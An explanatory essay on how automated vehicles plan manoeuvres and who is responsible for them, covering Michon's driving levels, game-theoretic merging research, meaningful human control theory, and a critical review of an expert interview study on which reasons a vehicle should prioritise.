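# The reasons behind automated vehicles' manoeuvres and who is responsible for them

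## How an automated vehicle plans a manoeuvre, and whose reasons it should follow

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. In some of these vehicles, a human driver must watch the road throughout; others carry only passengers or nobody. The software uses readings from cameras, radar and other sensors to estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, then selects what to do next. This is often a manoeuvre, a short driving action such as overtaking, merging, yielding or pulling over.

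Most manoeuvres serve several conflicting goals. Overtaking a slow cyclist saves time, but it may mean crossing a solid line or passing closer than the cyclist would like. Staying behind avoids crossing the line but irritates the drivers who have to queue. A human driver settles such a conflict on the spot and can usually give a reason afterwards. For an automated vehicle, people settled much of it months or years earlier, when they wrote goals, limits and priorities into the software or chose its training data. Engineers study how to do this well, and philosophers study who is responsible for the result. Both groups use the account of driving that the Dutch psychologist John Michon published in 1985.

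### Three levels of driving, four pieces of software

Michon divided the driver's task into three levels. At the strategic level, the driver plans the whole trip, deciding where to go, which roads to take, and whether speed matters more than an easy ride. These decisions hold for minutes or hours. At the tactical level, which Michon called manoeuvring, the driver deals with nearby traffic over seconds to a minute. At the operational level, or control, the driver steers, brakes and monitors the car over fractions of a second. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (Salvucci, 2006) describes tactical processes as those that govern safe interaction with other vehicles and the surroundings, and operational processes as those that handle the controls to keep driving stable. Each level constrains the one below it. A plan to leave at the next exit limits which overtakes make sense, and an overtake in progress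 determines how far to turn the wheel.

The division applies fairly well to software. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) leaves strategic tasks to the user, links tactical tasks to perception and motion planning, and links operational tasks to steering and speed control. A conventional planning system splits the work among four programs.

| Program | Michon's level | How far ahead it looks | What it passes down |
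|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Strategic | The whole trip | A list of roads, and the lane needed for the next turn |
| Behaviour planner | Tactical | Several seconds to a minute | A manoeuvre, such as "overtake on the left" |
| Trajectory planner | Tactical, shading into operational | One to several seconds | A curve on the road with a speed at each point |
| Controller | Operational | Fractions of a second | Commands to steering, motor and brakes |

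Companies draw these boundaries in different places, and planners that learn from data can merge several of the programs into one.

### One lane change from top to bottom

A designer can put a goal into these programs as a hard limit, a rule or a penalty. A hard limit removes every plan that violates it. A rule requires or forbids an action when some condition holds. A penalty lowers a plan's ranking without excluding it, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

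Suppose a vehicle is driving on a motorway at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h) behind a lorry. The speed limit is 33 metres per second, the exit is four kilometres away, and a car in the left lane is approaching from 60 metres behind at the speed limit.

The route planner has already picked this motorway, probably because it had the lowest travel time. The planner treated time as a quantity to minimise, but it would have treated a passenger's request to avoid toll roads as a rule. The one requirement it passes down is that the vehicle be back in the right lane before the exit.

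The behaviour planner then compares staying behind the lorry with overtaking it. Four kilometres take about three minutes at the lorry's speed and two at the speed limit, so overtaking saves up to a minute. The planner applies traffic law as a set of rules, under which the vehicle must not cross a solid line, must signal before overtaking and must keep right after passing. It applies safety as a hard minimum gap, which the designer has set at 30 metres in this example.

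That limit brings the passengers' comfort into conflict with courtesy to the other driver. The approaching car is closing at 11 metres per second, and the two cars have only 30 of the 60 metres in which to match speeds. Assuming constant acceleration, they must together reduce the closing speed at about 2 metres per second squared (11² / (2 × 30)). If the automated vehicle does this alone by accelerating hard, the other driver need not brake, but the passengers feel a firm push. If the designer has capped acceleration at 1 metre per second squared for the passengers' comfort, the other driver has to make up the rest by braking. Waiting for the other car to pass takes about six seconds and delays arrival by two or three. Whether the vehicle waits depends on how large a penalty the designer assigned to making another driver brake, and with no penalty it pulls out.

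Once instructed to change lanes, the trajectory planner compares many possible curves. It rules out any that would cross the road edge, exceed the tyres' grip or conflict with the predicted positions of other vehicles. For comfort, it penalises sideways acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A gentle curve is more comfortable but leaves the vehicle straddling two lanes for longer, so comfort again conflicts with safety. Designers combine such penalties in a weighted sum or rank them in strict priority order.

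Little of this reaches the controller, which compares the vehicle's position with the curve many times a second and corrects the steering and speed. Travel time and courtesy are no longer separate quantities and affect the controller only through the shape of the curve. An engineer who examines the controller after a collision may find that it followed the curve without error.

### How five seconds of foresight changed a merge

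The example treated the approaching car as an object with a fixed speed, but real drivers close or open gaps, partly in response to what the automated vehicle does. A planner that ignores this will either wait too long or force its way in. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) offered an early solution that still shows clearly where a designer's goals influence the planning.

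Their trajectory planner looked only half a second ahead, in five steps of a tenth of a second. Over so short a stretch, a merge brings mostly effort and hardly any reward. They therefore computed a second, coarser plan over five seconds, in ten steps of half a second. This longer plan is a game in the mathematical sense. At each step the automated car picks an action, the human driver responds, and each is modelled as pursuing a reward of their own. The human model is noisy: better responses are likelier, but none is certain. Working backwards from the end of the five seconds, the program calculates how much reward the automated car can expect from every starting situation. That number is the situation's value, V, and the short planner adds it to its own total:

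R = r(0) + r(1) + … + r(M) + V(situation at step M)

Here r is the reward at each short step and M is the last step. Nothing else in the short planner has to change. It still plans half a second ahead, but it now gives a higher score to plans that end in a promising state.

Fisac and colleagues tested this in simulation, on a two-lane highway with one simulated human driver. In the harder of two merges, the automated car started in the right lane, behind the human. It pulled ahead both with and without the value term, but merged in front only with it. In an overtaking test, the short planner accelerated and then braked to stay behind, while a version with the value term completed the pass. The short planner failed to overtake even when the researchers extended its horizon to two seconds and started it from several different initial trajectories, because it assumed that the human knew its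 plan in advance.

The rewards deserve as much attention as the success rate. Besides safety and progress, the researchers had given the automated car a preference for the left lane, a target speed slightly above the human's and a preference for being ahead. In the completed pass the car reached 39.94 metres per second, nearly five above its target. The target speed was a cost, and the gain from getting past outbid it. A more detailed version of the game produced a different tactic: the car drove up close behind the human, because its model predicted that the human would then change lanes. Fisac and colleagues themselves call this "tailgating". They also point out that the behaviour depends on the objective the designer specifies, which could include courtesy or a penalty for making others manoeuvre abruptly. That is correct, and it means that the tailgating was in effect a design decision,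 even if nobody sat down and made it. (What they call the "strategic" layer covers five seconds, so in Michon's scheme it is tactical.)

### Levels of automation

How much of this work the software does, and how much a person must supervise, depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels from 0 to 5, and Fernández Llorca summarises its 2018 text. At level 2 the software controls steering and speed together, while the driver supervises and does the rest of the driving. At level 3 the software does all the tactical and operational driving, but a driver must respond when it requests help. At level 4 nobody has to respond. The software works only within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. At the edge of that domain, a level 4 system must be able to bring the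 vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state. The levels describe a driving feature, not a whole car, and they leave out the strategic level of driving, which the user handles at every level of automation. Fernández Llorca proposes that responsibility lie with the human at levels 1 and 2, be shared at level 3, and not lie with the human at levels 4 and 5.

That proposal places heavy demands on drivers at levels 2 and 3. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite measurements in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from the software. Those handovers were not urgent, but a car at 33 metres per second covers more than 800 metres in 26 seconds, and making the driver responsible for that stretch does not help them control the car.

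### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" for the kind of control that would make such responsibility fair. The term began as a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) turned it into a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first observe that human presence is not enough for control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light goes on helps to cause the outcome, but has neither the information nor the options to control it.

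Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven find a better account in the work of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will. On this account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may accept that a stranger's need for help is a reason to go out into the street but be unable to go, so the reason doesn't affect what they do. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven extend this test from one person to a whole system, which for driving includes the vehicle, its users, its makers, the roads and the traffic law.

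Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances, so that if the reasons had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not the humidity. A system can also appear to track one thing while tracking another. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven recall an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. Similarly, if every cyclist in a vehicle's training data rode in a painted lane, the vehicle might learn to slow down for the paint rather than the cyclists, and it would still pass every test that included a cycle lane.

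Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. "Trace" has its usual sense in moral philosophy. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, so we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

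The theory's most important requirement is that the same person have both kinds of understanding. A manufacturer's engineers might know exactly when their level 2 system loses track of the lane, but regard supervision as the customer's job because the terms of use assign it to the customer. The customer might accept that responsibility but badly overestimate the system. On this theory there is then a responsibility gap, however carefully the lawyers drafted the terms, because neither party both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for supervising it.

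A vehicle can satisfy the tracking condition by following the reasons of designers or legislators rather than those of the person sitting in it. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven expect it to comply with all the traffic rules that the public authority sets, and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but possibly not with an individual driver's own interpretation of either. Changing the road can improve tracking as much as changing the software can. For example, a vehicle that handles pedestrians and cyclists badly may still be under meaningful human control if it runs in a separate lane where it never meets them. A system can also satisfy both conditions while serving a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven explicitly treat meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

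### Ordering reasons by their distance from the action

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed arranging the candidate reasons on what they called a proximity scale. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes their central example, a car that steers right. The driver intends to leave the motorway because she wants to get home, so that she can go to bed early and do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the turn. The intention to steer is close to the action in both time and simplicity. The plan to go home is further away and affects the steering only through closer intentions.

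Mecacci and Santoni de Sio extend the scale beyond an individual's plans to values and norms, including traffic law, which shape plans much as plans shape intentions. These values and norms form a normative level above Michon's three. Drivers and passengers typically hold the closer reasons, while governments and society at large hold the more distant ones. Calvert (2025) writes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that distant reasons describe why a system adopts a strategy and close reasons describe how it carries the strategy out. Calvert also describes a later extension that adds the vehicle itself and its surroundings to the scale.

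Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to reconsider a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla Model S on its "autopilot" setting drove into a lorry crossing the road. If only close reasons count, the car tracked its driver well, because it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that intention. Its sensors missed the lorry, and when he ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel, the system had no fallback such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside. They concluded, contrary to a common intuition, that a car with more automation, able to stop itself safely, would have been under more human control.

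They also sketched a policy that a designer could in principle program. The vehicle follows the closest available reason, unless it conflicts with a more distant one. In their example, a tired driver called John tries to accelerate past a road accident. His car locks him out of the controls, pulls over and instructs him to help, because a legal duty to rescue is more distant than his wish to get home. They say they are not campaigning for such a car, which many readers will find intolerable. Other policies could give the driver's own reasons more weight. The example shows that a reason's distance is not a measure of its importance. The scale sorts reasons by how they bear on an action, and somebody still has to decide which should take priority.

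### What moves a driver and what justifies the manoeuvre

A deeper problem, according to Veluwenkamp, is that the word "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which on a standard account is a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If she is wrong about the rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The proximity scale does not remove the ambiguity, since people can be mistaken about their distant plans as easily as about their next move.

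Much of the writing on meaningful human control treats reasons as intentions or plans, and so as motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the theory's appeal comes from accounts of personal responsibility, which need normative reasons. An addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks the ability to respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping.

The difference matters in practice to designers. Suppose a driver in a supervised car signals left and turns the wheel, believing the lane is empty when there is a motorcycle in it. Software that tracks motivating reasons helps the driver into the lane, while software that tracks normative reasons resists, because the motorcycle is a reason not to go whether or not the driver has seen it. Veluwenkamp's view clearly gives the better car here. It also makes the designer's job harder, because the designer can no longer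 say that the system did what the user wanted and must judge what actually justifies a manoeuvre. That judgement can go wrong in the same two ways as Alida's. She might have misread the weather, or failed to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. Likewise, a vehicle can miss the motorcycle, or detect it and give it too little weight. Better sensors help only with the first of these failures.

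Proponents of the theory have suggested that we can find the responsible person by asking whose reasons the vehicle was tracking. But on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons belong to nobody in particular. If the motorcyclist's safety is a reason for the driver to wait, it is equally a reason for the engineer and the regulator, so tracking cannot identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp considers several solutions and finds it most plausible that tracking should govern how the vehicle behaves and tracing alone should determine who is responsible. This seems right for automated driving, because the fact that a vehicle gives way to a motorcycle does not show who would have been at fault if it had not.

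In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) divides tracking into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them against each other, and acting on the result. Kozlovski argues that the weighing need not produce a single best action. Two seconds of a passenger's time and slight braking by another driver have no common unit, but the lane-change software still compares them, using a number that somebody chose.

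### Three questions about one manoeuvre

In the motorway example, the automated vehicle pulls out, the driver in the left lane brakes hard, and a third car runs into the back of the braking car. The question of who was responsible combines three separate questions.

One question is whose reasons were at stake in the manoeuvre. The passenger had a reason to save a minute. The driver in the left lane and whoever was following had a reason not to have to brake. The legislature had its own reasons for the rules on overtaking. Most of these people had no contact with the software and could not have changed its code.

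Another question is who had a duty to provide for the left-lane driver's reason. The designer set the 30-metre limit and the penalty for making another driver brake. A regulator could have required a larger gap. If the vehicle belonged to a fleet, the company running it could have kept it off busy motorways. Any of them could have had this duty without sharing the driver's reason.

The last question is who answers for the failure, and "answer" can mean several things. Kozlovski separates accountability, which means being a fitting target of blame or sanctions, from answerability, which means being in a position to explain and justify what happened. A third notion, attributability, concerns whether the action reflects the person's own values. The engineer who set the braking cost may be the only person able to explain the manoeuvre, while legal action is taken against the company or the supervising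 driver. Calvert and colleagues report a similar division among four kinds of responsibility gap. In one, nobody can fairly be blamed. In two others, nobody can adequately explain what happened, either to the public or among the people involved. In the fourth, the people who design or use the system are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. If the vehicle on the motorway was at level 2, its driver had full authority to brake or steer back. Whether the driver was able to do so depends on how many seconds passed between the wheel first moving and the other car having to brake. Over the 30 metres, the driver had neither the ability nor the authority to control the vehicle.

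## What eighteen experts said a vehicle should consider

In the motorway example, the designer's penalty for making another driver brake determined whether the vehicle pulled out. Before setting such a penalty, someone has to decide which reasons the software should take into account. In *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology asked people who work on automated vehicles which human reasons a vehicle should track when it plans a manoeuvre. They chose ordinary driving because much of the earlier work on the ethics of automated vehicles deals with rare crashes in which somebody is bound to get hurt.

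Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) released a preprint of the article under the same title in July 2025. Both versions use the same interviews, but they differ in their guidelines and in their account of what the main table shows.

### Who the experts were

The researchers contacted 35 experts, first through their own professional networks and then through referrals. Eighteen agreed to take part, twelve from universities and six from industry. They included specialists in motion planning, ethics, traffic psychology, safety and law. Each interview took place online and was planned to last 45 to 60 minutes.

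The experts first answered three open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the plan. The researchers divided the answers into separate statements. In each statement, they distinguished the behaviour the expert wanted, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for it, such as the pedestrians' safety. They then grouped the reasons into thirteen categories.

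Suryana and colleagues had not fixed the number of interviews in advance, so they checked afterwards whether eighteen was enough. The last four interviews added nothing to the thirteen categories already found. This is some evidence that the main themes had settled, but it is weaker than it sounds, because according to the published table, five of the thirteen categories came from one expert each. The same three people supplied all five, so without them the list would have had eight categories. Suryana and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive. Their invitation email described the study as being about trade-offs in overtaking, which may have influenced the examples people gave.

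The sample is also geographically narrow. Seven of the participants worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. The article's figure of seven countries counts those where the researchers had contacted people. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues mentioned participants from Germany, Japan and China, none of whom appear in their list. They dropped that sentence from the journal version and now say the findings reflect predominantly Western norms. Suryana (2026) repeats the caveat in a doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

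One expert said that Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping into the road, whereas in California the same behaviour could seem improper or even immoral. If two Western places differ this much, a wider sample might well have produced different reasons, or the same reasons in a different order. The paper also suggests that later studies include regulators, insurers and urban planners. Nobody took part in this study as a cyclist or passenger, so the experts spoke on behalf of both groups.

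### Thirteen reasons at four levels

The table below condenses Suryana and colleagues' published table. The columns are Michon's three levels of driving and the normative level above them. Each cell lists the people whom the researchers associated with that row's reason at that level, and a dash means no expert raised the reason at that level. "Vulnerable users" are people such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body to protect them. The last column shows how many experts raised each reason.

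| Reason | Normative | Strategic | Tactical | Operational | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Lawmakers | – | Road users | Designers | 6 |
| Social appropriateness | Road users, public, local community | – | Road users | – | 5 |
| Environmental impact | Public, designers | Designers | – | – | 1 |
| Fairness | Public, road users | Designers | Vulnerable users | – | 6 |
| Efficiency | – | Designers, occupants | Road users | – | 3 |
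| Acceptance | – | Occupants | Occupants | – | 1 |
| Cultural adaptation | Lawmakers, local community | Designers, road users | Road users | – | 2 |
| Safety | Designers, public | Road users | Road users, vulnerable users | Designers | 8 |
| Interaction management | Designers, public | Designers | Occupants, road users, vulnerable users | – | 9 |
| Comfort | – | Designers, occupants | Occupants, road users | – | 4 |
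| Continuous control | – | – | – | Designers | 1 |
| Control transition | – | – | – | Designers, occupants | 1 |
| Vigilance and readiness | – | – | – | Designers, occupants | 1 |

Social appropriateness is about whether people nearby find the driving courteous and unthreatening. Acceptance is about whether passengers and society come to trust the technology. Interaction management means working out what other people intend and showing them what the vehicle is going to do. The last three rows mainly concern vehicles that still need a driver. The experts wanted such a vehicle to monitor the road constantly, to give enough warning before handing back control, and not to depend on a driver who has stopped paying attention.

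Twenty-three of the 52 cells are empty. The authors warn against reading much into this, since any reason could in principle arise at any level. The questions probably account for some of the gaps, because one of the three asked specifically about moral aspects and none asked about steering or braking. All the entries in the operational column come from three experts.

### Law, time and safety at different levels

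Rule compliance appears at three levels. At the normative level, four experts treated obeying traffic law as a duty to society. One said that the vehicle should follow the rules even when moral guidance is unclear, because the rules remain a stable reference. The legal specialist added that a vehicle which follows the law faces fewer unclear choices. At the tactical level, another expert wanted the vehicle to behave like a "good driver" whom others can predict. Under the one operational entry, the vehicle should warn others when somebody runs a red light and record the violation so that enforcers can assign responsibility. This entry concerns other people's compliance and has little to do with the moment-to-moment control that defines the operational level.

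At the strategic level, efficiency mostly concerns the passenger's time. One expert said that the vehicle should consider a passenger's wish to arrive sooner. Another wanted it to balance speed against safety over the whole trip and, according to the preprint, pointed out that a vehicle that accepted no risk might never move. At the tactical level, efficiency concerns the time of other drivers, whom a hesitant vehicle holds up. These interests often coincide, but on the motorway, pulling out saved the passenger up to a minute and made another driver brake. A designer who gives the planner a single "efficiency" goal therefore has to decide whose time it measures.

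Safety is the only reason that appears at all four levels. At the operational level, experts wanted vehicles to detect sudden obstructions early. At the tactical level, they wanted safe merging, extra room where something blocks the view, and braking for a driver who runs a red light. At the strategic level, they wanted low speeds in pedestrian zones, no unnecessary manoeuvres, and plans for failing sensors. At the normative level, a safety consultant said that matching the speed of surrounding traffic can be safer than keeping to the posted limit. Safety can therefore be a reason to break a rule that other experts regarded as a moral baseline.

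The experts also differed over whose safety should come first. One industry consultant said the vehicle should prioritise its own occupants in uncertain situations. Suryana and colleagues report this remark in their text but not in the table, and it conflicts with the principle they later derive.

### How far the coders agreed

It is not always obvious why a reason belongs in one column rather than another. The table lists slowing down for pedestrians as strategic, for example, although slowing for people nearby is tactical in Michon's scheme. The researchers had the same difficulty when they checked their own work. One of them listed reasons, and members of the team then independently marked each one as moral, strategic, tactical or operational. A reason could belong to more than one group.

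Suryana and colleagues measured the agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each mark 10 reasons out of 100 as operational, but only two of those reasons are the same. They disagree about 16 reasons and agree about 84, but almost all of that agreement is on reasons that neither of them marked. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

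In the study, one pair of coders reached a kappa of 0.77 for moral reasons and another pair reached 0.62 for tactical ones, both respectable figures. Kappa was much lower for strategic reasons (0.11 to 0.22) and operational reasons (0.00 to 0.18). The preprint contained no kappa values, so the journal version is more transparent about coder agreement.

The authors reply that the experts often spoke ambiguously and that the categories overlap. They cite research suggesting that disagreement between coders can reflect real subjectivity in arguments about values. They also discussed every discrepancy until they reached a consensus, which is normal procedure but doesn't show that another team would choose the same labels. Kappa also tends to be low for rare labels, which may partly explain the operational figures. Rarity explains the strategic figures less well, since eight of the thirteen categories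 have a strategic entry.

The definition of a reason may have added to the trouble. The researchers adopt Veluwenkamp's view that the relevant reasons are normative, meaning facts that justify an action. But for coding, they define strategic, tactical and operational reasons as "motivations or intentions". A coder who looks for the fact that justifies a manoeuvre and one who looks for the intention behind it could easily classify the same sentence differently.

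This weakens the layered map more than it weakens the list of reasons. An engineer can't learn from the study whether efficiency belongs in the route planner or the behaviour planner if its coders barely agreed on which reasons were strategic. The coders also classified reasons, whereas the columns of the published table classify the vehicle's behaviour. The researchers sorted the behaviour in a separate step, for which they report no agreement figures.

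The order of priority among safety, law and convenience comes from later questions about a single scenario. It is a different kind of hierarchy, and low kappa values don't refute it. The researchers acknowledge that part of it rests on their own subjective reading of what the experts said. The rest comes from a ranking that the experts gave directly.

### People affected and people responsible

In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues wrote that their framework assigned responsibility to lawmakers, designers, occupants and road users. In the journal version, they describe the same groups as people whom the vehicle's behaviour affects, or whom the experts referred to when justifying it. This greatly changes what the labels in the table mean, though the labels themselves hardly changed.

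The later reading is clearly better. One tactical entry under safety is that the vehicle should leave extra room for vulnerable users who might appear, and it is labelled "vulnerable users". If the labels assigned responsibility, cyclists would be responsible for the room a car leaves them. The problem is even plainer in an entry under fairness, where one expert said that designers should provide a safe fallback and should not blame users for lapses of attention. The researchers summarise this as a safety duty of designers, but they label it with the general public and road users, who benefit from the duty rather than bear it.

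Other entries are labelled with the people who would have to act, such as the designers who must make the vehicle detect obstructions. The table therefore mixes people who have a stake in a manoeuvre with people who have a duty concerning it. After the crash in the motorway example, the table could help to list whose reasons were at stake, but a court could not use it to determine who should have provided for those reasons or who must answer for the failure.

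### A late passenger behind a slow cyclist

After the open questions, the experts watched a short video and read a description of it. In the scenario, a passenger is travelling to an important meeting in an automated vehicle and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the vehicle keeps its speed. The vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at half that speed. The road is divided by solid double yellow lines, which vehicles may not cross from either side. No safe passing zone is in view, but the opposite lane is empty.

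Each minute behind the cyclist delays the passenger by 30 seconds, so two minutes would make them one minute late. The description does not specify how long the cyclist will stay in front, or whether a "safe passing zone" is a stretch where the markings allow overtaking or a place where overtaking would be safe. An expert who assumed the second meaning had a much stronger reason to keep the vehicle behind the cyclist.

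Suryana and colleagues asked the experts to predict what the people in the scene would do next and why. Some experts also volunteered what the vehicle should do, and the researchers keep these answers separate from the predictions.

Experts who predicted that the vehicle would stay behind mostly gave two reasons. Its makers would have programmed it to obey the line, and passing would be risky. The paper cites six experts to explain why the vehicle would overtake, but five of them described a human taking over the controls. One said the software would follow the rule and the driver, short of time, would override it. If they are right, the designer's goal governs the vehicle only until it delays the driver too much. The driver then sets the goal that decides the manoeuvre, and would be the obvious person to hold responsible for it.

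This answer works only if someone in the vehicle can drive it. The description mentioned a passenger but gave no level of automation, so the experts had to make their own assumptions. Those who assumed that nobody could take over gave other reasons, such as emissions and public acceptance.

The experts' preferences looked different from their predictions. Only one, the legal specialist, said that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. The paper cites six who thought it should overtake, even across the double line. Some of these argued that a slow vehicle disrupts traffic and so creates other risks. Others said that a cyclist may find it stressful to have a car close behind, or that passengers will lose patience with the vehicle's caution. One would have taken the wheel and overtaken. The question had not asked for preferences, so the remaining experts can't be assumed to favour overtaking.

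One of the six was the expert who had earlier called traffic rules a stable reference when moral guidance is unclear. This need not be a contradiction, because people often support a rule in general but make exceptions when they see a particular case. That is a good reason to ask about particular cases, but it also means a designer could get different instructions from the same person depending on how the question is asked.

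### What British law says about the double line

The sixth expert who predicted an overtake, a safety consultant working in Britain, expected the vehicle itself to do it. The consultant said British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour (mph).

That is nearly right. In Britain the equivalent marking is a double white line, which drivers must not normally cross when the line nearest to them is solid. The government's summary of the 2022 changes to *The Highway Code* confirms that Rule 129 lets drivers cross it if necessary, provided the road is clear, to overtake someone cycling at 10 mph or less. The full rule, reprinted in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, extends the exception to horses and road maintenance vehicles. Drivers should leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 mph and more at higher speeds, and should wait behind if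 they can't.

The exception covers the vehicle in the video only if it was travelling at 20 mph or less, because the cyclist was riding at half its speed. The experts did not know the vehicle's speed. If it was doing 30 mph, the cyclist was doing 15, and a British driver would have had to wait. The description also said that vehicles may not cross the lines, so the expert was applying the law of their own country instead of the rule in the scenario.

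Still, the answer shows that the conflict between obeying the solid line and overtaking the cyclist comes partly from how lawmakers write the rule. Where the British exception applies, a designer doesn't have to decide whether the vehicle may break the law for the sake of smoother traffic. Lawmakers have already weighed the line against the delay, and they allow a vehicle to cross it to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. They, rather than the designer, have to defend that figure.

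### Ranking the cyclist, the passenger and the policymaker

The researchers then asked directly whose intentions should matter most. The passenger wanted to pass the cyclist and reach the office on time. The cyclist wanted a safe distance from the vehicle. The road policymaker wanted both to stay in their lanes for everyone's safety.

Seventeen experts gave a ranking. Twelve put the cyclist first and five put the policymaker first. Nobody put the passenger first, and nobody put the cyclist last. Suryana and colleagues publish the totals for each position, and these allow only three complete orders:

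| Order of importance | Experts |
|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 |

Experts who favoured the cyclist mainly cited the cyclist's lack of protection and the duty to minimise harm. Those who put the policymaker first argued that regulation makes traffic safe and predictable for everyone, and some saw policymakers as legitimate representatives of the public. The passenger ranked low because the vehicle already protects them and being late matters less than being hurt.

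The paper summarises the result as vulnerable road users first, the safety of the wider system second and individual convenience last. This is correct as a majority view, but the majority is narrow on the second step, where ten experts put the policymaker above the passenger and seven did the opposite. The most common single order places the passenger's punctuality above the policymaker's line.

Putting the cyclist first also does not settle what the vehicle should do. The vehicle can give the cyclist a safe distance by staying well back or by passing in the opposite lane. The choice depends on whether the policymaker's line matters more than the passenger's meeting, and the experts ranked the line higher by ten to seven. Read literally, the ranking supports staying behind, which only the legal specialist had openly preferred. One could reply that a cyclist who dislikes being followed also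 has a reason to want the car to pass. Several experts believed this, but the ranking question mentioned only the wish for a safe distance. The experts also ranked three manoeuvres (staying behind, passing within the lane, and passing in the opposite lane), but the article does not cover those answers, which would have helped here.

The eighteenth expert, a researcher in technical validation and travel behaviour, refused to rank anyone, arguing that legal and safety obligations should determine the vehicle's behaviour and that trading one person's preferences against another's is the wrong way to decide. The objection has force, because a double line, unlike a passenger's wish to be on time, binds the driver whatever anyone prefers. And if normative reasons belong to nobody in particular, as Veluwenkamp argues, then the cyclist's safety is no more the cyclist's reason than the policymaker's.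 However, several experts thought that the legal obligation and the safest course might differ in this scene, and appealing to both obligations does not settle which the vehicle should follow.

### From three guidelines to a priority principle

Both versions of the study end with three guidelines. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues proposed that a vehicle should always put safety first. If strictly obeying the law conflicted with values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the vehicle should be pragmatic, provided that it fully maintained safety. It should obey the law by default, with limited exceptions where a rule conflicted with more important values.

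In the journal version, Suryana and colleagues call the result a principle of reason prioritisation and tie it more closely to the cyclist scenario. The first guideline now puts the safety of the most vulnerable road users before the interests of better-protected people such as passengers. The second keeps the law as the default but allows a carefully limited departure if obedience would endanger vulnerable users or harm collective interests, which include avoiding discomfort, confusion and indirect risks. As before, the vehicle must fully maintain safety. The third requires any departure to serve the public good and not just the occupants' convenience.

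Under the preprint's guidelines, efficiency could justify crossing the line on an empty road, but under the journal version's principle, the passenger being late for a meeting is not a good enough reason. The change probably came from the ranking, which the preprint had left for future work and in which nobody put the passenger first.

But the new restriction may have little effect. A vehicle that passes the cyclist for its passenger's sake usually also helps any drivers waiting behind, so a designer could nearly always claim a public benefit. In this case the benefit is partly assumed, because the written description mentions no queue and some experts added the other drivers themselves. If discomfort and confusion also count as collective interests, a fairly small inconvenience could be enough to justify breaking the law. The legal specialist and the expert who refused to rank would presumably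 both object to that.

The condition that the vehicle must fully maintain safety is hard to apply because moving into the opposite lane almost always adds some risk. In a strict priority order, where a lower goal counts only when the higher ones are tied, even a tiny added risk to the cyclist would rule out overtaking, however long the delay. The experts who favoured overtaking evidently treated safety as a threshold instead. They wanted the opposite lane to be clear and the cyclist to have enough room, and once the manoeuvre met those conditions, they let other reasons decide. Applying this threshold requires somebody to choose how much room is enough.

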